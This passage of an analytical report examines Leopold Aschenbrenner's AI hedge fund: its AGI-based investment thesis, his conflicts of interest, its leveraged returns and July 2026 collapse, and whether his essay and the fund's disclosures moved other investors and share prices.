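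Another economist's two models give opposite answers. Maresca (2025) found that belief in transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes his 2026 model, in which the rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Safe rates can fall partly because people save more when they fear a disaster they expect to survive, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Losing one's job to a machine could be such a disaster. If the 2026 model is right, low rates are weak evidence of what investors expect, and the bond short could fail even if AGI arrives on time.

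That bet would pay well if it worked. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long-term government bonds would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points, and someone betting against it would gain about that much. Aschenbrenner told Patel there was a serious chance of real rates above 10% by the end of the decade. But the bet costs money every year that rates stay low, and Dubach found that it had not paid off by May 2026.

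Higher rates could also hurt the fund's shares. In the simplest model, a share is worth its next dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. If *σ* is 2 and growth doubles from 2% to 4%, the interest rate rises from 5% to 9%. The gap widens from 3 percentage points to 5, and the share loses 40% of its value. If *σ* is 1, the higher interest rate and faster growth cancel out, and if it is below 1, the share gains value. Aschenbrenner expected shares to fall at that stage, so his plan depended on selling them in time.

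### Aschenbrenner's financial interest

Aschenbrenner has almost all his money in the fund, which his friends see as a sign that he means what he writes. But he told Patel that a friend had jokingly called the firm "perfectly hedged for me". His investments would gain if AGI arrived this decade and made his skills less valuable, and if it didn't, the firm would do badly but he would still be in his twenties and smart. A large stake in AI companies also shows that he expects AI to grow, but he could hold one without taking AI's dangers seriously.

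His departure from OpenAI is better evidence of candour. By his own account, which Dubach repeats, he gave up nearly $1 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He told Patel that he started the firm partly to be free to speak, because most people who understood AI worked at laboratories or in other jobs that kept them quiet.

But a fund manager has other reasons to keep quiet or to exaggerate. Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner's policy advice could raise the value of his investments. A trillion-dollar cluster would benefit cloud companies, and a government project would benefit power companies and defence contractors. Financial analysts normally have to disclose such interests, but essayists do not.

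Aschenbrenner was open about the firm, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) introduced him as its founder at a talk that September. In the essay's last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he mentions "going all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023", meaning he had put everything into Nvidia with borrowed money. He does not say whether he still held the shares in June 2024. If he did, he stood to gain from any rise in the share price the essay caused, even though his fund had not yet taken in any money. The PDF version opens with a note about his time at OpenAI that does not mention the firm.

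In March 2026 his AI fund held puts that would have gained from a fall in Nvidia's shares, and other holdings that would have gained from more spending on AI. Readers who know only that he runs an AI fund therefore can't tell which outcomes would make him money. Outsiders learn about such positions only weeks later, if at all.

Some of his advice would have cost AI investors money. He wanted laboratories to accept expensive security measures and perhaps to stop for six months when AI became dangerous. He wrote that before his fund held any investments, and it would be harder for him to be candid if he thought a pause was necessary while his fund depended on high share prices.

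### Objections from safety circles

Some people in safety circles felt betrayed by the essay and the fund, and thought Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some of them "basically think he sold out". Another former colleague said Aschenbrenner either no longer thought the risk of extinction was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous". On LessWrong, a forum popular in these circles, the user jeffreycaruso quoted Aschenbrenner's remarks about making 100 times one's money and asked what had happened to his concerns about safety.

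The charge of hypocrisy is weak, because Aschenbrenner never shared his critics' wish to slow down. He calls superintelligence dangerous, but he thinks the safest course is for the United States to build it first. That requires American chips and power stations, so investing in them is consistent with his views. The charge of bias is stronger, because he now has a financial reason to keep believing that more construction is safe, and he may not notice how it affects his judgment.

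A contributor to a forum for effective altruists argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's fund would profit from faster progress even if it made AI less safe. The fund's backers also seemed more interested in economic growth than in the risks of AI, so they would put little pressure on him to urge caution. The contributor called this a reason for nervousness but not a full rebuttal, and was less concerned about the fund because they expected most of Aschenbrenner's influence to come through governments.

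The same contributor gave reasons the fund might do good. AI safety research depends on a few large donors, and Aschenbrenner could become another if he chose to give his money away. Running the fund would also give him contacts and knowledge that could improve his advice. Effective altruists have long defended "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the money. But the contributor had become warier of plans to save the world by first becoming a billionaire.

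Short timelines create a problem for such plans. If AGI arrives in 2027, money a fund earns by then will come too late for much of the research meant to make it safe. Chow and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a short timeline, that donors should borrow at today's low rates and spend on safety immediately. Aschenbrenner replied to Patel that people underrate the decade after AGI, when "capital will really matter". That is a good reason to be rich in the 2030s for someone who expects to survive until then and have some say in what happens, but a poor one for someone who thinks the main danger comes earlier.

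A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that "at the level of Leopold's fund, you're meaningfully providing capital" for the AI race. Buying existing shares on a stock exchange does this only indirectly, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. The company benefits if the purchase raises its share price, since it can then raise money more cheaply by selling new shares. This effect would be tiny for Nvidia but could matter more for a small bitcoin miner that needs money to convert its sites, and the fund has concentrated on companies of that kind.

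## The fund's gains and losses, and what they show

Aschenbrenner's investors roughly tripled their money in 2025, multiplied it by more than five in the first half of 2026 and then lost about two-thirds of it in July. Those who had invested at the start were still far ahead, but those who joined at the end of June had lost most of their money.

### Returns since the launch

The fund's first public result was a gain of 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. In *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the blogger Varun (2026) gives returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2025. On 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and 1,551% since it began, according to 胡's (2026) Tencent News report, *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金*.

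These figures are consistent. Removing the later gains from the 1,551% leaves 48% for the period from launch to June 2025, almost exactly the 47% reported for the first half of that year. The fund must have lost about 12% in the first quarter, because it gained 67% in the second quarter but only 47% over the half-year.

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to June 2025 | 48% (implied) | $148 |
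| July to September 2025 | 33% | $196 |
| October to December 2025 | 56% | $306 |
| January to June 2026 | 439% | $1,651 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $578 |

The last two rows also match what Aschenbrenner wrote to investors in November. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was up 88.5% for the year through September. A 439% gain followed by a 65% loss leaves 5.39 × 0.35 = 1.89 times the original money, a gain of about 89%. The fund lost 67% in July alone, so it gained about 6% over August and September.

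The table makes the fund's results look better than they were for its investors as a group, because most of the money came in after the start. The roughly $225 million of starting capital would have grown to about $3.7 billion by June 2026, a small part of what the fund then managed. The rest came from people who invested later and from the gains on their money. The fund was close to its largest just before its worst month, so much of the money it lost belonged to people who had missed most of the earlier gains.

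### How large the fund was

Reports of the fund's size before the crisis range from more than $20 billion (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*) to $45 billion (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, CNBC). Son also reports that about $10 billion was left at the end of July. A 67% loss that left $10 billion implies a starting size of about $30 billion, if investors added or withdrew little during the month. That is consistent with "more than $20 billion", since according to 胡 the fund had already passed $20 billion by about May.

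If all of the $45 billion had been investors' money, a 67% loss would have left about $15 billion, not $10 billion. The $45 billion therefore probably includes assets bought with borrowed money, although Fortune (2026) calls it "capital". Varun puts the loss at about $35 billion, the difference between the $45 billion and the $10 billion, which would be one of the largest trading losses in history. But if part of that difference was debt that the fund repaid, its investors lost something closer to $20 billion.

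The fund's 13F filings are a poor guide to its size or its returns. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), its listed holdings quadrupled from $0.25 billion to $1.01 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The fund apparently lost 12% that quarter, and the holdings grew because Aschenbrenner was buying shares with new investors' money. By March 2026 the total had reached $13.68 billion, but more than half of that was put options, which a 13F counts at the full value of the shares they cover.

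The same mistake can exaggerate losses. Klotter (2026), in the German market report *13F-Filing*, noted that the total fell from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September, and called this a 92% crash in the fund's value. Most of the fall came from the fund selling shares, and its actual loss for the quarter was 65%.

### How borrowing magnifies a fall

Fortune, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. At the lower ratio, a fund with $100 from investors would borrow $300 and buy $400 of shares.

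| Fall in share prices | Value of shares | Loan | Investors' money left | Shares held per dollar of investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $300 | $100 | $4 |
| 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 | $6 |
| 20% | $320 | $300 | $20 | $16 |
| 25% | $300 | $300 | $0 | – |

A 20% fall destroys 80% of the investors' money, because the loan stays the same size. Leverage also rises as prices fall, as the last column shows. After a 10% drop, the fund would have to sell $120 of shares, a third of its holdings, to get back to four dollars of shares per dollar of investors' money. If the fund is large enough, those sales push prices down further, and it has to sell again.

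Lenders can force such sales with margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral. If they make the fund sell everything after the 20% fall, it keeps $20. If it puts that $20 back into the shares and prices then rise 25%, to where they began, it has $25. Someone who bought $100 of the same shares without borrowing has the full $100 again. The fund can therefore lose three-quarters of its investors' money even if its manager is right about where prices are going.

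The actual fund cannot have been leveraged four to one across its whole portfolio. At that ratio, a 17% fall in its holdings would be enough to cause a 67% loss, yet memory shares, among its main holdings, fell by about 30% in the worst month for chip companies since 2002. A fund with four dollars of memory shares for each dollar of investors' money would have lost everything. Four to one on $30 billion would also mean $120 billion of holdings, far more than any report has given. The ratio may have applied only to the listed shares. By the last week of July, about a third of the holdings were stakes in private companies, which did not fall with the stock market each day.

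### The crisis of July 2026

胡 reports that at least one of the fund's prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their shares, had put it on a watch list because its holdings were concentrated and volatile. The broker had asked for more collateral several times in the past year. Hedgeweek reports that Jefferies had refused to take the fund as a client because of concerns about its hedging.

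The Free Press reports that Aschenbrenner had shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit because he expected AI models to replace their products. If the whole market had fallen, these shorts would have worked as a hedge, because their profits would have covered part of the losses on chips. But the shorts relied on the same belief about AI as the fund's holdings. Investors who came to doubt the AI boom had a reason to sell chip makers but no new reason to sell software companies, which the boom was supposed to ruin. In July the software shorts did not make up for the losses, and the fund's options made the margin calls worse.

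The fund's holdings were also less varied than they looked. It owned shares of companies in memory, cloud computing, electricity and converted bitcoin mines, all because it expected technology companies to keep spending more on AI. When traders began to worry that this spending was not earning enough, they sold all of these shares at once.

On 23 July Intel's shares fell after it published its results, and unnamed sources later told reporters that Aschenbrenner had been selling. On 24 July, in the letter that announced the 439% gain, he described the falling market as a rare chance to buy. Fortune reports that rival traders had worked out what he owned and were shorting it because they expected he would soon have to sell.

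According to *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues, 2026), he spent the following week, the week of his wedding, trying to raise cash from some of the largest hedge funds. On the morning of 30 July, after talks through the night, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of a listed portfolio worth about $16 billion for less than the market price. The money went to repay lenders, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan.

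"We let you down this month," Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that day, in a letter seen by Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters. He admitted that the fund had come unacceptably close to a permanent loss of capital. He also compared the selling of shares associated with the fund to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison is partly fair, because traders who expected him to sell helped cause the sale. But they could do so only because he had borrowed so much that a fall in prices would force him to sell.

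In a later letter, dated 24 November, he wrote that the fund had closed its short positions and sold about half of its listed holdings in late July, according to Duprey (2026) in *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month*. Press accounts at the time reported that it had sold most or all of those holdings. Both could be true if the fund had already sold many of its shares earlier in July. Most of the $10 billion that remained was in private companies.

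The case resembles Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates that failed in 1998. *Cry over Leverage* (2026) puts that fund's leverage at about 25 to one, with more than $125 billion of debt, and 14 banks had to rescue it to protect the financial system. Aschenbrenner's fund borrowed much less for each dollar of capital, and a single buyer was enough to end its crisis. Long-Term Capital Management is also an example of a fund that borrowed too much without a theory about AGI.

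### The Anthropic stake and the planned relaunch

Blockworks' *Friday Charts* points out that the sale to Citadel allowed Aschenbrenner to keep his private investments. These were hard to sell, and the largest was in Anthropic. He had preferred a hedge fund to a venture fund because he wanted liquid markets, but the fund's liquid investments nearly destroyed it in July.

The fund's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $5 billion shortly before the company went public on 19 November. By the time of the November letter, it made up about half of the fund, according to Duprey. Hedgeweek reports that the portfolio was 70% listed and 30% private after the share sale, but much of the listed part was Anthropic, which had been private until then. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

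Aschenbrenner soon began investing again, and by 6 August the fund had made a new $400 million bet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. At the end of September its largest listed holding was more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund still held them, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5% of its assets. Without borrowed money, the fund could survive a loss of that size.

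On 19 November Hedgeweek, summarising the *Financial Times*, reported that he had discussed a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with banks and investors. It would use leverage again and might raise new money in 2027, though he had not settled either plan. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending, but the talks included Jefferies, which had earlier turned him down.

The letter to investors five days later was more cautious. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund is taking no new money for now and has stopped borrowing and shorting. Aschenbrenner expects to short again one day and may borrow again at lower levels. He is hiring a chief risk officer and promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

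### What the returns prove

Even after July, the fund was up 478% in under two years, far more than most investors ever achieve. The gain could have come from a good forecast, a good choice of shares, leverage or luck, and the returns alone cannot show how much each contributed.

The best evidence for the forecast is what Aschenbrenner published before the fund had any money. He predicted that Nvidia's 2025 revenue would far exceed analysts' estimates, and it did, passing $200 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. That prediction would count in his favour even if his fund had lost money, but it concerns spending on chips. The fund's profits came from the same spending, so they are not evidence that a machine will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027.

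Simply holding AI shares would also have made money. Nvidia was worth about $3.3 trillion in November 2024, when the fund made its first sale to investors, and $5.2 trillion in May 2026, a rise of almost 60%. The fund had gained 1,551% by the end of June. Some of the difference must be due to his choice of shares, because he moved into memory, power and converted bitcoin mines while many investors were still focused mainly on Nvidia.

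Leverage could explain much of the rest. Suppose the fund had kept its whole portfolio at four-to-one leverage throughout the first half of 2026, adjusting it every month. It would have made 439%, before interest and fees, if its holdings rose by about 8% a month, or 60% over the half-year. At the same leverage, July's loss would correspond to a 17% fall in the holdings. Someone who owned the same things without borrowing would have been up by about a third for the year at the end of July, compared with about 80% for the fund.

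On these assumptions, leverage left anyone who had invested in January better off, even after the crash. The risk was still not worth taking, because the fund came close to a total loss, from which it could not have recovered. For someone who joined at the end of June, leverage turned a 17% loss into a 67% one. The real portfolio was more complicated, with options, shorts and private stakes that rose in value without any borrowing, so leverage could have contributed more or less than this.

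Buying private shares also takes access, which is different from foresight. Aschenbrenner had good connections in the industry, and his wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Many people who shared his opinion of Anthropic had no way to invest in it before November 2026.

The role of luck in the fund's returns is the hardest part to measure. Fortune reported in 2025 that some people saw Aschenbrenner as a "rare genius" while others called him a "lucky novice". The fund's record is less than two years long, and nearly all of it depends on a single bet on AI spending. The period also favored anyone who was very confident about AI and willing to borrow. Whoever took the most aggressive position would probably have had the best returns and become famous for them, even without special insight.

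The July losses are weak evidence against the forecast for similar reasons. Other investors in the same shares also lost money. According to Goldman Sachs data cited by 胡, Asian funds that pick shares to buy and short had lost an average of 18.6% for the month by 28 July, possibly their worst month on record. A month of falling prices shows that investors had become less willing to pay for AI companies' future profits, but it reveals very little about what AI models will be able to do in 2027.

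### A failure of risk management or of the thesis

Stanciuc draws the usual lesson, that Aschenbrenner may well be right about AI's need for infrastructure but that heavy borrowing and a lack of diversification undid the fund. The figures partly support this. Aschenbrenner's main predictions about chips and spending were holding up that summer, and a fund with the same shares and no loans could have waited for prices to recover. He has since made changes, such as hiring a risk officer and ending the borrowing, which suggest that he also sees July as a failure of risk management.

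But he had known about the danger for two years. In 2024 he told Patel that avoiding a blow-up was one of his most important tasks. He took the risk anyway, most likely because he was confident in his thesis. An investor who believes that AGI is a year or two away and that prices do not reflect it will tend to see borrowing less as a missed opportunity and any fall in prices as a chance to buy. He reacted this way on 24 July.

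The Free Press compares his approach to "going full Kelly", Wall Street slang for pursuing the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The phrase comes from the Kelly formula, which gives the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet at even odds, the share of one's money to stake is twice the chance of winning, minus one. A bettor with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20%, but one who believes the chance is 80% will stake 60%.

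If the true chance is 60%, the first bettor's money grows by about 2% per bet in the long run, while the second bettor's shrinks by about 8%. Both have the odds in their favour, and the second loses only because of overestimating them. An AGI forecast can cause the same problem. Calling an event 80% likely when it is 60% likely is a fairly small error, but it is enough to ruin an investor who sizes each bet by that forecast.

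Aschenbrenner has partly accepted this explanation. In remarks quoted by Varun, he has since said that the firm had an "arrogant West Coast attitude" towards people in New York whose views on AI seemed insane, and that "the market humbled us". That attitude was part of the original investment case. People in San Francisco may have been better than Wall Street at predicting AI, but the fund also needed to know how far prices could fall before other investors agreed with it, which New York's traders and lenders understood better.

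His confidence in AI has not changed. In the November letter he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and suggested that the leading laboratories could together reach $1 trillion a year in revenue by 2027, more than seven times the combined rate of Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn. The fund now has no loans, so no bank can force him to sell if his predictions are years too early. But he is still staking a great deal on one view of AI. Half of the fund is in Anthropic, so a 50% fall in its share price would cost his investors a quarter of their money.

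## Whether the essay and the fund moved other investors

Aschenbrenner's profits show how he used his own forecast, but a market signal has to change how other people invest. His essay may have persuaded readers to buy AI shares, his reputation may have brought money into his fund, and the fund's disclosures may have led other investors to copy its trades.

### Readers who became investors

The best testimony comes from Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge-fund investor who put his own money into the fund. He told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative" and that the fund's thesis reminded him of the few people who foresaw the subprime mortgage collapse. But he was also impressed that Aschenbrenner and Shulman were AI insiders. He now advises the fund, so he has some interest in its reputation. The four anchor investors' backing is poor evidence that the essay persuaded investors, because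 they had already agreed to back the firm when it came out.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's new model set off a sell-off in AI shares. Goldman also reports that Aschenbrenner bought during the sell-off, and that a major technology fund kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." This is the clearest case of his opinion changing another investor's decision, and it came before his fund had published any returns. However, the story is second-hand, and Goldman names neither the technology fund nor the analyst.

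The only evidence that the essay itself moved other investors is anecdotal. According to Goldman, technology founders and investors shared it eagerly, but that doesn't show that they bought anything because of it. Bond investors apparently did not accept its more extreme economic claims, since real interest rates have hardly moved.

### Money for the fund

Better figures exist for the money that came to Aschenbrenner himself. His fund reported in Form D notices to the SEC that it had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026 and $4.35 billion from 135 by September. These are running totals since the fund's first sale in November 2024. They leave out investment gains and do not subtract withdrawals, so they measure total contributions rather than the fund's value.

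As a rough check, a separate filing shown in HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* lists 81 owners in April 2026, with 14% of the fund held by non-Americans and gross assets of $9.3 billion. The number of owners may be lower because they were counted earlier or because some had left. If investors had put in only about $1.76 billion, most of the $9.3 billion must have come from gains and borrowing.

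Early investment in the fund is the better evidence of Aschenbrenner's reputation. The fund had about $1.5 billion in assets by the summer of 2025, after a gain of roughly 50% since its launch, so investors had probably put in around $1 billion before it had a full year of results. They were trusting a 23-year-old who had never managed a fund. The essay must have helped persuade them, though so did his contacts and his time at OpenAI.

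The later money looks more like a response to the fund's returns than to the essay, which had been public since June 2024. The fund raised $2.59 billion in the six months between the two notices, more than in the previous sixteen months, and it had roughly tripled its investors' money in 2025. The September notice doesn't show how much of that $2.59 billion arrived before the July crash, but probably most of it did.

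The fund's best-known backer is Jane Street, a trading firm that rarely gives money to outside managers, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that Jane Street said after the crash that its stake was flat for the year but still up since it first invested. An investor who had held the same stake since January would have been up by almost 80%, so Jane Street probably added money during 2026, when the fund was already famous for its gains.

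Jane Street may not have needed the essay to believe in AI either. It had invested early in Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and it backed the chip startup MatX and the cloud company Fluidstack alongside Aschenbrenner's fund. An investor like this may have chosen Aschenbrenner because it already agreed with him.

### Other funds with similar bets

At least two other AI funds grew quickly in the same period. Hedgeweek reports that Value Aligned Research Advisors, which two former quantitative traders launched in March 2025, soon managed $1 billion. Turion, backed by Steve Cohen's firm Point72, reached more than $2 billion after starting in 2024. Several of these funds bought shares in the same companies, such as the power producer Vistra.

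The people who run either fund are not known to have credited the essay. "Value-aligned" is a common phrase among effective altruists, which suggests that the first fund's founders may have moved in similar circles to Aschenbrenner, but they could have picked up the same ideas there without him. Raconteur describes a wider fashion for single-theme funds, in which investors give money to a few managers with a clear story. Aschenbrenner may have benefited from that fashion more than he started it.

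### What a 13F shows and hides

Copying is easier to trace because it starts from a public document, the 13F list of holdings that managers must file within 45 days of the end of a quarter. For the quarter ending 31 March 2026, the deadline was Friday 15 May, but Arkolith's records give the fund's filing date as 18 May. When nothing appeared by the deadline, traders speculated that the fund had asked the SEC to keep its positions secret, according to ForkLog's *Aschenbrenner's picks and shovels*.

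A delay of that length can make the list useless. The next filing, for 30 June, was due on 14 August, two weeks after the fund had sold much of its listed portfolio to Citadel. Anyone who copied the filing that day was buying shares that Aschenbrenner had owned before the crash but might since have sold.

A 13F leaves out short positions, private stakes and most foreign-listed shares, so two of the fund's most successful investments were missing from its filings. The fund reportedly bought shares in SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, in late 2024, and Hedgeweek put Anthropic at about 20% of the portfolio in mid-2026.

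Options are hard to interpret too. Bankless reports that the March filing included puts on $1.6 billion of Nvidia shares and $2 billion of a fund that holds chip companies. The filing does not give the puts' strike prices or expiry dates, so readers cannot tell whether they were a large bet or a cheap hedge.

The fund's total counts options at the value of the shares they cover, which misled people about its growth. Reuters reported that the fund "managed" $13.7 billion in March and had grown by 148% since the end of 2025. But Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* shows that options made up $9.82 billion of that, leaving under $4 billion in shares. BitcoinMiningStock calculates that shares and call options, which gain when prices rise, fell from $5.5 billion to $5.2 billion. The fund had become more cautious about chips during the quarter.

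### Share prices after the disclosures

Shares in two small companies jumped on 18 May, when the March filing reached traders. *HIVE Digital Rockets 34%, T1 Energy Jumps 20% on Aschenbrenner Buzz* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the jumps to social media posts about the filing. It also compares them with the moves in other shares the fund was known to own, which most coverage of such jumps leaves out. The prices below are from that morning, and the holdings' values come from Blarkad.

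| Company | Fund's shares on 31 March | Price change on 18 May |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE Digital (bitcoin mining and AI) | Under $44 million, if any | +34% |
| T1 Energy (renewable energy equipment) | $44 million | +20% |
| CleanSpark (bitcoin mining) | $104 million | Almost none |
| Riot Platforms (bitcoin mining) | $142 million | −2% |
| CoreWeave (AI cloud) | $556 million | −6% |
| Applied Digital (data centres) | $320 million | −8% |

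The four larger holdings fell by an average of about 4%, so T1 Energy outperformed them by 24 percentage points. A rising market cannot explain T1's jump or HIVE's. T1's shares tend to move 1.78 times as much as the market and HIVE's 3.44 times, so the market would have had to rise by at least 10% that day to produce either jump.

Moadel wrote that neither company was among the confirmed purchases, but T1 Energy does appear in the filing. The jumps had little to do with how much Aschenbrenner had bought. He had raised his CleanSpark holding from 1.64 million shares to 12.28 million, according to Webull's *CleanSpark Stock Pulls In Bigger Bet From Situational Awareness Hedge Fund*, but the stock's price hardly moved. Traders seem to have rushed to buy stocks that were new to them, or cheap enough for a little buying to move the price.

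Ten days later the fund disclosed a stake of about 5% in the AI cloud company Nebius, worth $2.6 billion. Nishant (2026) of Reuters reported that Nebius shares rose 6.4% that day, though another version of the report gave 9% and an early version gave more than 10% before the market opened. A 6.4% rise would have earned the fund about $166 million on paper from the reaction to its own disclosure. But Nebius shares had already risen 162% in 2026, and the company had just reported quarterly revenue nearly eight times that of a year earlier. A 6% gain in such a stock is much less unusual than T1's 20% gain.

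Disclosures of large stakes are more informative than 13F filings because they are more recent and can cover foreign companies. Shares in Taiyo Yuden, a Japanese electronics manufacturer, rose by up to 6.7% after the fund revealed that it owned 11.62% (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness builds 11.6% Taiyo Yuden stake as AI bet re-emerges*). SharonAI's shares also rose on 30 June, when the fund's stake reached 19.9% (Benzinga, *SharonAI Stock Soars After Former OpenAI Researcher's Fund Increases Stake To 19.9%*, 2026).

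It is less clear who was buying. Autopilot, an app that lets people mirror the disclosed holdings of well-known investors, launched an Aschenbrenner portfolio in March that attracted about $32 million, according to The Next Web's *His AI fund lost 67% in a month*. More than 5,000 people kept about $28 million there after the crash. They had lost about 30% in July, less than half as much as the fund, because the app does not borrow. About 30% of the portfolio was in Nebius, so they owned about $8 million of a company worth more than $40 billion in May. If copying moved Nebius's share price, most of the money came from investors outside the app.

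### The July sale

The fund had its most visible effect on prices when it was selling. 张 reports in *拯救AI交易* that two of the fund's main holdings, CoreWeave and the memory company Sandisk, fell by almost 60% at their worst. On 30 July Citadel bought the fund's shareholdings at a discount of more than 10%, and those stocks led a rebound. Nebius rose by more than 30% from its low the day before, and Bloom Energy by as much as 40%.

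But the fund did not start the fall. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that chip shares had lost 12% in two sessions by 3 July, while investors moved into software companies. The fund was still buying Taiyo Yuden shares in mid-July, so its lenders had probably not yet forced it to sell. In a Bank of America survey that month, 82% of respondents named global chip shares as the most crowded trade. Many other investors were therefore exposed to the same fall, whatever Aschenbrenner did.

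Strong results that Microsoft had just published also contributed to the rebound, by easing fears that AI spending would not pay off. Microsoft's shares rose 15.5% on 30 July, adding more than $400 billion to its value, according to The Motley Fool's *Did Ken Griffin Just Save the AI Trade* (2026). Good news about AI spending would have lifted Nebius and Bloom Energy even without Citadel. Max Kettner, a strategist at HSBC, said the market had spent three weeks wondering who was behind the second stage of the fall, and could now look ahead. Investors may have welcomed the explanation partly because it let them stop worrying about AI spending.

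The evidence that the fund's losses spread to another investor is firmer. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly on its stake in the fund and partly on Asian shares, and then reduced its risk across several strategies. A person familiar with the matter told Doherty and colleagues that the fund's troubles had dragged down prices across equity markets. This kind of influence came from borrowed money and forced sales, so a fund with no view on AGI could have had the same effect by holding the same shares with the same debts.

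### A build-out already under way

A simpler explanation for the rise in AI shares is that large technology companies were already increasing their AI spending when the essay appeared, and their suppliers' profits rose. On this account, Aschenbrenner joined a boom early and described it well. All the money he had raised by September 2026 equals about 0.6% of the $740 billion that the four biggest spenders planned to spend that year.

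Spending by technology companies explains Nvidia's rise better than it explains T1 Energy's 20% jump in a morning. That spending sets the demand for chips and power, but investors decide which small companies they expect to benefit, and a well-known fund can draw their attention to one. The fund may therefore have briefly moved some small shares. It is much less likely that the essay started the wider rise in AI shares or changed how much the large companies spent.

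### A better test

An event study could separate these explanations for the filings. A researcher would first record when each disclosure became public, to the minute if possible, since databases disagree on whether the March 2026 list dates from 15 or 18 May. For every share in it, including those that made no headlines, the researcher would use several months of earlier prices to estimate its normal relation to the market and to other AI shares:

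expected return = *α* + *β* × market return + *γ* × sector return

Here *α* is the share's usual drift, and *β* and *γ* measure how strongly it follows the market and the sector. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.5, the share's expected return is 3% on a day when the market gains 1% and the sector gains 4%. If the share rises by 10% that day, its abnormal return is 7%.

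The researcher would average these over all the holdings, exclude companies that had published results that week, and run the same test on similar shares the fund did not own. Prices over the following month would matter as much as those on the first day, because a lasting gain would suggest that investors had learned something, while a temporary one would suggest a burst of attention. The fund had filed only eight 13Fs by December 2026, and because shares in the same sector tend to move together, forty holdings in one filing would provide far fewer than forty independent tests.

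The essay's effect would be much harder to study because it has only one publication date, 4 June 2024, and people read it over the following weeks and months, while AI companies kept producing news. A researcher could check whether shares in power and memory companies did unusually well that week, but a small effect could not be told apart from ordinary price movements. Asking the fund's 135 investors when they read the essay, and what else they knew about Aschenbrenner before they invested, would probably reveal more.
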